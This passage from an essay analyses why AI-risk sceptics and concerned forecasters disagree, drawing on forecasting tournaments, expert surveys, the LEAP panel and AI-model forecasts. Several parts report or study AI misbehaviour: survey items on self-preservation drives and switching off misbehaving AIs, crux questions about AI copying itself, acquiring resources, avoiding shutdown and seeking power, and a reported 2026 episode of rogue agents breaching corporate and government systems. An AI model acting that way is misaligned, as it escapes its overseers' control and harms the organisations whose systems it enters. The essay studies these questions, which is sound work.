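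A consistent forecaster should get the same risk from both directions, which gives each side a way to check its answer. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% accepts that five independent conditions are all necessary for safety. The sceptic must then be, on average, 99.98% sure that each condition will hold. A concerned forecaster at 20% needs to be only about 96% sure of each, so someone can give a high estimate and still think that each safety measure will probably work. The sceptic could still reject the premise and argue that if one measure fails, another will probably catch the problem.

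As in the nuclear forecasts, modest disagreements about each step could account for the whole gap. If disaster requires six steps, giving each a 32% chance makes the probability of disaster about 0.1%, while giving each a 76% chance makes it about 20%. Gus, one of the sceptics, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%. But none of the sceptics finished the project above 2% for an existential catastrophe, so Gus must have given the remaining steps at most about a 13% chance of all happening.

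#### When the steps depend on each other

Both groups can go wrong by treating the steps towards disaster as independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that AI is fairly easy to control. If it is, each of six steps towards disaster has a 20% chance of happening, and if it is hard to control, each has a 90% chance. The average chance per step is 41%, and multiplying six of those together gives 0.5%. The correct answer is 16%, because almost all the danger comes from the case where AI is hard to control and the steps tend to happen together.

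The same mistake makes the concerned group's calculation too pessimistic. Suppose safety requires six conditions, each with a 98% chance of being met if AI is easy to control and a 50% chance if it isn't. With the same 70% chance that control is easy, multiplying the six average probabilities gives a 66% risk of disaster, but the correct figure is 38%.

If both groups have been ignoring these connections, correcting the mistake would raise the sceptics' estimates and lower the concerned group's. The groups would converge through argument, without either having to accept the other's reference class. But nobody has measured how many participants made the mistake, and a sceptic who is almost certain that AI will be easy to control would hardly change their estimate.

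### Can anyone argue the disagreement away?

The case for thinking that this disagreement is irreducible has four premises:

1. An estimate for an unprecedented event depends partly on a judgement about which past cases resemble it.
2. The event belongs to several classes with very different rates.
3. No neutral rule tells everyone which class to use or how to weight them.
4. No evidence available before the event will settle the choice.

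If all four are true, people can share everything they know, make no mistakes and still disagree, for the same reason that people with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

The first two premises are hard to dispute in the case of AI. A forecaster who works only from mechanisms still needs some experience to judge how likely each step is, and the technology and species classes clearly have different rates. The third premise is true as stated, but there can be good reasons to reject some choices even without a neutral rule. There were in the nuclear example, where rejecting those choices cut the range of answers from a factor of 30 to a factor of less than three. The fourth premise is a prediction about evidence that nobody can yet know to be true or false. The argument therefore shows that some disagreement may be reasonable, but not that a disagreement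 as large as 0.1% against 20% is.

#### Naming the method

One reply is that the two sides are arguing over a confused label, "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people used the term for many different things, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounded like science fiction. His impression was that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He thought people were giving the other methods credit that reference classes had earned on ordinary questions.

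He recommended dropping the term and naming the method. He also separated reference classes from analogies, which rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. His example of an analogy was the choice between seeing AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. By that standard, neither the sceptics nor the concerned group has a base rate like Flyvbjerg's for railways. This should make both sides less confident, but it wouldn't close the gap alone because it doesn't give either side a replacement estimate.

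#### Testing the methods on past cases

Forecasters could also check old predictions to see whether base rates or causal arguments did better. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for anyone who makes many predictions at once. A hospital with thousands of patients, for example, can check its forecasts separately for smokers, runners and people over 50. But the paper says these tools can't solve the problem for an individual case, and human extinction is an individual case.

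The forecasters also have to choose which past cases to use. A sceptic might choose failed alarms such as overpopulation and the Y2K bug, while a concerned forecaster might choose experts' pre-2020 warnings of a pandemic. If they agreed on a list in advance, they could learn which method works better for disasters in general, but they would still have to decide how far the result applies to extinction. Humanity has survived every past threat, so they cannot use that record to test whether a method distinguishes dangerous cases from safe ones.

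#### Splitting the question

Some parts of a forecast have better statistics than the whole, such as how often crises become conventional wars or how often software fails after testing. Opponents can settle those parts by splitting the question. For AI, however, the groups in the 2023 project already agreed about one of the largest parts. Their median probabilities that AI would outperform people at most mental work by 2100 were 90% and 88%. If a catastrophe requires AI of that kind, their final estimates rise only to 0.13% and 23% once it exists, and still differ by a factor of about 170. The groups therefore disagree about what powerful AI would do, which is the part with the fewest past cases.

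#### Averaging over the classes

The remaining reply is to give some weight to every plausible reference class. Suppose the technology class implies a 0.1% risk and the species class implies 20%. The table shows the results of averaging these estimates in two ways.

| Weight on the species class | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.11% |
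| 10% | 2.1% | 0.17% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 18% | 13% |

If one of the two classes is right and the forecaster doesn't know which, the average of probabilities is the correct one to use. This makes very low estimates hard to justify. A sceptic who is 90% sure that AI is like other technologies should estimate about 2%, and would have to be 99.9% sure to stay near 0.1%. People are often wrong when they claim to be 98% sure, so that much confidence needs a good defence.

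Sceptics have possible defences. They could treat both classes as rough measurements of the same risk, which would make averaging log-odds reasonable and would barely change their forecasts. They could say that the species class implies far less than 20% by 2100, because displacement could take centuries. They could also propose more classes, such as past predictions of the end of the world, and each one with a low rate would pull the average down.

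Of the four replies, only averaging comes close to reconciling 0.1% and 20%. If a sceptic gives the species class 10% of the weight and a concerned forecaster gives it 90%, their estimates become 2.1% and 18%. The ratio between their estimates falls from 200 to about 9, roughly the ratio between the AI experts' and the superforecasters' estimates in 2022. They would have to agree on the weights to get closer.

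## Worldviews, trust and group loyalty

Forecasters need some reason to give the species comparison 10% of the weight rather than 90%. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that such reasons often have little to do with AI. Their fourth hypothesis about the 2023 adversarial collaboration was that the sceptics and the concerned participants had different worldviews, which would lead them to disagree on other subjects too.

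### How a worldview differs from a prior

A worldview here means a person's general expectations about things like how fast societies change or how often persuasive arguments turn out to be right. A prior is the probability a person assigns to a single claim. Two people can share a prior on AI catastrophe and still react differently to the same argument, because one expects such arguments to be right more often than the other does.

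Suppose two forecasters both start at 0.1% and hear a persuasive theoretical argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. The first thinks someone would produce such an argument 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time even if it weren't, because people are good at imagining disasters. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the first forecaster's estimate rises to 0.15%. The second thinks the figures are 90% and 5%, a ratio of 18, so the second's estimate rises to 1.8%. After another independent argument of the same quality, their estimates are 0.22% and 24%. That is close to the gap between the two groups in 2023, although these forecasters started with the same estimate and heard the same arguments.

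The first forecaster would be just as suspicious of a theoretical argument about a financial crash or a new virus, so it makes sense to speak of a worldview and not just an opinion about AI.

### What separated the groups in 2023

The sceptics were less willing to trust theory without demonstrations. On a call with Wesley, a concerned participant, the sceptic Blake said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has something like mathematics behind it. Gus, another sceptic, had come to distrust thought experiments after discussing many of them at college. Wesley thought the basic case for concern was simple: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone and don't know how to control what it would want.

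The forecasts fit this difference. If experts accepted a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030, the median concerned participant would become far less worried, while the median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast. But the concerned group would have chosen the experts, so the sceptics may have distrusted those experts rather than the theory.

The groups also disagreed about how well people would respond to danger. Several sceptics expected people to restrict or shut down AI systems that started causing harm. Teshi, a concerned participant, called the leading laboratories reckless and said they neglected even simple precautions. The sceptics' forecasts for 2030 did not consistently show more confidence in institutions. They were far more doubtful than the concerned group that the US government would require testing, and they gave only a 5% chance that developers would try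 to disable an expensive AI after it sought power, compared with the concerned group's 30%. The sceptics probably expected fewer alarming systems and so less reason to act, so these forecasts don't show how well they thought people would respond once a danger became obvious.

The third difference was the expected speed of change. Ash, a sceptic, argued that if a new technology were going to be widely available in 2030, a consumer market for it should already exist in 2023. The concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up research and make such comparisons useless. Yet the sceptics' median chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 was 20%, twice the concerned group's, and they were as confident as that group that AI would surpass people at most mental work by 2100. They seem to have expected slow change in society more than in AI itself.

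Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. One group thought it was the claim that AI will kill everyone, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the other thought it was the claim that humanity will keep surviving alongside something more intelligent.

### An explanation or a new name?

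If the only evidence that someone distrusts theory is that they reject the theory of AI risk, calling that distrust a worldview merely renames the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred worldviews mostly from what participants wrote about AI, and left a detailed study for later. They said they didn't know why some people rely on multi-step arguments and others on past cases, but suggested a mixture of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality and social incentives.

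They did offer one argument that the disagreement goes beyond AI. If the groups had disagreed only about facts, learning a new fact should have changed people's minds. But they also acknowledged that reading and discussion had given participants little new evidence about the future of AI. Without new evidence, people who disagreed only about facts would also have kept their views.

Researchers could better test the worldview explanation by first asking forecasters about other subjects, such as how quickly a new vaccine will reach most of the world or how much they trust a chain of reasoning about a bank failure, and then checking whether the answers predict their estimates for AI. The explanation would be weaker if the answers did not predict those estimates, or if people who gave the same answers disagreed about AI as much as everyone else did.

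The 2022 tournament provides some indirect evidence of a general difference in outlook between specialists and superforecasters. Specialists gave higher estimates for extinction from nuclear weapons and from AI, by similar ratios. But different specialists answered each question, and people may worry more about the subject they work on. Since the groups agreed about natural risks, any difference in outlook would have to concern people and their technology.

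### A survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for patterns in the beliefs of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
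|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would work, while those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to develop drives of its own. Yet safety researchers agreed only slightly more than the others that AI would develop such drives. The difference was much larger on whether people could turn off a misbehaving system.

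The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Field concluded that communication about AI safety should start with the basic concepts. That might help with experts who have never encountered the arguments, but the sceptics in the 2023 project could explain instrumental convergence and still put the risk near 0.1%. The correlation could also arise because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it.

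The survey is too small to support strong conclusions about safety researchers. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. The statements were all about AI, so the clusters can't show whether the respondents differ in outlook on anything else.

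Respondents didn't divide neatly into two sides either. Before reading a passage Field assigned them, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people responded to both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both.

### Arguments on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses AI models to compare what guests said about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between 2018 and 2026. Two models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third combined the results. The models then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and searched for premises that couldn't both be true. They found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. A "root" disagreement is one that would remain even if the pair settled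 all their other disagreements.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual: what is or has been true | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts, only about one in nine was about values, and the rest were about definitions. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they expect different outcomes from AI. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks safety measures won't keep up and that nobody gets a second chance after an existential failure.

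The method could have missed disagreements about values, because speakers often leave values unstated. The models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises from the rest of the argument. Disagreements about values were proportionally more common when guests discussed AI companions, but there were too few of those arguments to rule out chance. Koçak and colleagues also cited the 2023 adversarial collaboration as independent support, but its participants mainly estimated probabilities of defined events, so they had little occasion to argue about what they valued.

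The data come from one podcast, whose guests often talk about science and technology. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted arguments against AI-written summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, but this check wouldn't catch mistakes in the summaries.

The podcast study shows where arguments diverge, but not why people believe their premises. LeCun, for example, claims that AI breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. That is a causal premise, but it could also be part of a wider belief that people generally cope with new technologies. The results therefore weaken the case that the two sides want different things, but they do not rule out a difference in worldview. Koçak and colleagues also warned that disagreements about causes and forecasts could harden into identity conflicts, which evidence would do less to resolve.

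### Whose change of mind would count

In the 2023 project, the most informative question for 2030 in each group was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The typical concerned participant would still have learned a little if superforecasters had raised their median to 5%, but the typical sceptic would have learned nothing if alignment researchers had halved their estimates.

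Seven of the nine sceptics who answered a question about how they would respond if the researchers changed their minds wouldn't have changed their own forecasts at all. Gus explained that if the researchers' reasoning didn't convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them to a new view.

The comparison may overstate how closed the sceptics were to the other side. A superforecaster median of 5% would be more than ten times the 2022 figure, while an alignment researcher who halved an estimate of 30% would still be at 15%, far above any sceptic's estimate. Even a sceptic who respected the researchers might learn little from that change. It would have been fairer to ask sceptics what they would do if the researchers' estimates fell to 1%.

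People may follow their peers out of deference to evidence or out of conformity. If a friend with good judgement stops eating at a restaurant, you might stop because she has probably learned something about the kitchen, or because you don't want to be the only one in your group who still goes. Rosenberg and colleagues thought deference to evidence was more likely in their study, because participants seemed to treat a peer's change of mind as a sign that surprising information had appeared. But people may not notice or admit that they conform, so asking about their future beliefs can't rule out conformity.

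An experiment could help separate deference to evidence from conformity. If people defer to evidence, their peers' opinions should matter less once they have seen what their peers saw. If they conform, they should still shift towards the group, especially when others can see their answers.

Forecasters who treat colleagues' opinions as evidence can also go wrong, by counting one person's judgement several times. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%, has five worried colleagues, and doubles the odds for each one's opinion. The estimate should rise to about 24% if the colleagues reached their views independently, but only to 2% if four of them are repeating the fifth. The same mistake can produce false reassurance. A forecaster who starts at 10% and halves the odds for each of five relaxed colleagues ends at 0.3%, but should stop at about 5% if all five rely on one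 person's judgement.

### Motives on both sides

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more generously when it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. Rosenberg and colleagues mentioned it as a possible reason for the lack of convergence but didn't measure it. Both sides have plausible motives. A safety researcher's job, friendships and sense of purpose may depend on the danger being serious. An engineer at an AI company may want to believe its products are safe. Superforecasters have a reputation for staying calm when others exaggerate, and may not want to be seen falling for a scare.

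In Field's survey, industry respondents were the most likely to call the risks of AI overstated and safety researchers the least likely. Their jobs may have changed their beliefs, but people who already thought AI was dangerous also had more reason to choose safety work. Surveying students before they choose a career, and again some years later, would help separate the two effects.

Admitting in public that an opponent was right can also hurt a forecaster's career or seem disloyal to their group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates in 2023, which is evidence against the idea that careers or loyalty kept them from changing their minds. But three of the six credited politicians' growing attention to AI, which may well have been the true reason but did not require them to concede anything to the sceptics. The sceptics could also concede something without changing their estimates,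 since several called even a 1% risk serious.

The project may have encouraged group loyalty. The organisers sorted people into two groups, and at least two participants, Teshi and Blake, wrote of opposing "camps". Blake objected to the labels because he also considered himself concerned about the risk. Organisers could test for this effect by collecting a private estimate from each participant as well as a public one. If opponents' private estimates were closer together than their public ones, part of the public gap would come from loyalty or embarrassment.

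None of these motives shows which side is wrong. A researcher whose career depends on a danger may still have assessed it correctly, and so may a forecaster who enjoys being calmer than others.

### Newcomers at a public talk

People with no side to defend may be easier to persuade. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

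Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
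| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. The average estimate across all 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. The experts' fall came from only two people, so it could easily be chance.

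The event seems to have increased disagreement among attendees. Familiarity had no significant relation to their estimates before the talk, but afterwards the more familiar attendees tended to give lower estimates. This is the reverse of the pattern Field found, in which the least informed were the least worried. However, the audience was unusual because its median estimate before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

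A talk like this is weak evidence of what happens when opponents meet. Kestin and Soares called the conversation two-sided because Kestin raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that training on human writing helps AI understand human values, but no opposing expert was there to develop those objections or answer Soares's replies. The study also had no comparison talk by an equally skilful sceptic, which might have moved newcomers in the other direction.

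The newcomers also differed from the participants in the 2022 and 2023 exchanges, most of whom had already heard the main arguments and given an estimate. People can encounter many new considerations the first time they hear the arguments, but may encounter none after hearing them repeatedly. Attendees answered the second survey right after hearing Soares, one of the study's two authors, so some may have felt pressure to agree even though their answers were anonymous. Nobody surveyed them again weeks later, after they had had time to hear the other side.

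## What happens when near-term predictions resolve

After four months of discussion, the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed about AI about as much as before. Events might bring their views closer together, because forecasters can't easily dispute a result such as an AI system reaching gold-medal standard in a mathematics contest. Some of their shorter-run forecasts have now resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute has kept collecting new ones.

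### Discussion with feedback

The Good Judgment Project provides the best evidence that discussion can make forecasters more accurate. It randomly assigned some people to forecast alone and others to join small online teams, where they shared information and challenged each other's reasoning. In a book about the project, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported that after the first year the teams were on average 23% more accurate than the individuals.

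Because the assignment was random, teamwork probably caused the difference. But everyone received accuracy scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. The feedback probably helped teams learn whose arguments to trust, because they found out within months if a member had argued persuasively for a forecast that turned out wrong.

Participants in the 2022 tournament had no such feedback on their forecasts for 2100. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also cautions that tournaments use specific, dated questions with clear answers, such as whether an incumbent will win the next election, and that these questions leave out much of the messiness of real situations.

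### The first 38 answers

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-year. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the questions separated stronger forecasters from weaker ones.

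Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
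| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65. But all four resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who didn't expect it was likely to underestimate all of them. The results are therefore much weaker evidence for the experts' forecasts than four independent successes would be.

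The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

On all these questions, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI and less accurate on climate. Different specialists answered the two sets of questions, so this pattern may not reflect a single outlook. The results show how groups can have similar overall scores even when one is clearly more accurate on a particular subject.

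Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change can score well on such questions and still miss a catastrophe. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't reliably beat the trend rule.

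### Why equal accuracy doesn't settle the long-run dispute

Neither group was much more accurate than the other, so the results don't give outsiders a reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100. The institute also divided individual participants into four groups by short-run accuracy. The more accurate of these four didn't consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. A link could still exist, because 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, but nobody can yet use this record to decide whose estimate to trust.

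The experts' better forecasts of AI progress favour their view of AI risk only to the extent that fast progress was more likely if AI is going to cause extinction than if it isn't. Suppose both groups agree that it was twice as likely. The experts' estimate of extinction risk would then rise from 3% to 5.8%, and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.76%. The gap in percentage points would almost double, and the experts' estimate would still be nearly eight times the superforecasters'.

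The superforecasters' estimates had also stayed low in 2022 when the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. A superforecaster who learns that AI is advancing faster than expected learns much more about when it will become powerful than about whether it will kill everyone.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine. Both groups think he probably won't, and outsiders would learn very little from that result because it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views of existential risk.

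### Timing and impact

The institute now tracks opinion through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project with monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first white paper, covers 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the survey of April and May 2026, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the next one, in May and June.

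| Median forecast in 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Year AGI arrives, if it does so before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| US, UK or EU restricts the release of an AI system by 2030 | 50% | 50% |

For this panel, AGI means a commercial system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

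In 2022 the superforecasters were much more doubtful than the experts that AGI would arrive by 2030. In 2026 their median date for its arrival was three years earlier than the experts'. The gap on timing seems to have closed, but the two surveys used different definitions and different experts, and either could account for much of the shift.

The wording of such questions also affects what the forecasts measure. An early report treated forecasts of what other panellists would say as ordinary probabilities. The institute corrected it after the blogger titotal and others objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel. On the AGI question, panellists likewise forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so their dates partly reflect what they think their colleagues will accept.

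The panel provides better evidence on a related question because the institute asked the same people twice. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is comparable to electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

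Neither a new panel nor a new scale can explain that fall. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, as they might if events had shown their estimate was too low. However, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

The same survey shows how quickly feedback can arrive. When it opened in April, the best AI system had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

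### Has the gap on risk closed too?

LEAP uses the tournament's threshold for AI-caused catastrophe, a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The experts' median forecasts in the May and June survey depended strongly on how fast AI would progress before 2030.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
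| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. So by 2030 the experts will probably have seen evidence that could double or roughly halve their estimate for 2100. The questions in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were typically expected to produce much smaller changes.

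The institute's summary gives these medians only for experts, so it's unclear whether the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe rose along with their estimates of AI's importance. Comparing the new experts with the 2022 superforecasters could misleadingly suggest that the experts had come most of the way towards the superforecasters. In 2022 the AI experts' median for a catastrophe by 2100 was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%, a ratio of 5.6. Replacing the 12% with LEAP's 5% would cut the ratio to 2.3.

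But the two groups of experts were different people. The institute recruited LEAP's experts for a general panel on AI, not for a tournament about existential risk, so they may always have been less worried. A real test would need both groups' medians from the same survey, preferably from people who had answered before.

The superforecasters don't seem complacent about AI in general. They gave a higher probability than the experts to an event that killed 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage, while the public gave it only 35%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, while others doubted it. Two people could therefore agree about smaller disasters and still disagree about one that kills a tenth of humanity.

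Some people inside AI companies give much higher figures than the panel. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Arvind Narayanan advises LEAP, although he doubts that any method can produce reliable estimates of this kind. In the introduction to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, he and Sayash Kapoor say they object to forecasts of existential risk from AI, not to forecasting in general.

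### The 2023 cruxes after the incidents of 2026

Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had named events that would change their minds if they happened by 2030. Some broadly similar events had happened by late 2026. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year, and that OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most advanced models over safety concerns.

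| 2023 question | Related event in 2026 | What the question asks for beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Do evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | AI agents broke into outside systems | A finding that covers all three abilities |
| Do two AI disasters occur, the second ten times worse than the first? | Many breaches | At least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage within three days, then the larger disaster |
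| Do developers try to disable an expensive AI that sought power? | OpenAI paused training | An attempt to disable a particular system for that reason |
| Does the US government require testing before deployment? | It suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models | A general requirement that applies before release |

The differences affect how questions resolve. The suspension in the last row came on 12 June, two days after LEAP's survey on government restrictions closed. It resembled what the survey covered but didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

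Answers from 2023 suggest how much the breaches might move the sceptics. The median sceptic expected to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the three abilities. If the breaches persuaded that sceptic that the finding, which had seemed very unlikely in 2023, was now as likely as not, their estimate should rise to about 0.5%. The median concerned participant would stay at 25% either way, so the ratio between their estimates would fall from 250 to about 46.

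However, people don't always react as they predicted. In 2023, the political response to AI reassured several concerned participants. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told the Harvard Gazette that the recent incidents had provoked a reckoning among the public and policymakers. The breaches could therefore make someone more worried about AI's abilities but less worried about society's response.

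The two groups could also draw opposite lessons from the same breaches. A concerned participant might conclude that companies can't reliably control their own agents. A sceptic might note that people detected the breaches and a leading company stopped training, which is roughly how several sceptics had expected humanity to cope. As with the missile alarms that were caught, both could become more confident in what they already believed.

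The most direct way to find out would be to ask the same 22 people for new estimates. The organisers could compare each person's revision with the one their 2023 answers implied, and ask which events had caused it. They would also need to ask how likely each remaining crux event is, since agreement about the past few months wouldn't guarantee agreement about the next few years.

### Forecasts by AI models

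In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources, and gives probabilities with a short explanation. At launch, AIRO used four models and reported the median of their answers. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the models with LEAP's experts.

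| Catastrophe caused by AI | AI models, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

AI systems have a good record on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 on questions from data sets. By July one system ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which more often require judgement about new events. But the 2022 tournament found no link between people's short-run accuracy and their views of long-run risk, and there is no obvious reason to assume one among AI models.

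Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, although some experts don't agree that there is a problem. AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. AIRO also uses conditional questions. When each model assumed that AI abilities would reach the upper part of that model's expected range by March 2027, the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

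The institute is studying this ability with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay many times from the same saved position. They can change one decision, observe how often each outcome follows, and compare a model's forecast with those frequencies. Alexander notes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the experiment might still show how much less accurate models are on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones.

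Agreement among the four models would be weak evidence. OpenAI built two of them and Anthropic built the other two, and models from the same company probably share much of their training. All four can also find the same articles and published estimates when they search, and they could repeat LEAP's medians or AIRO's earlier results with small changes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging the four forecasts would be about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

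The models didn't agree closely. For a catastrophe by 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, a gap of 1.7 in log-odds. In 2022, the AI experts and superforecasters were 2.1 log-odds apart on extinction.

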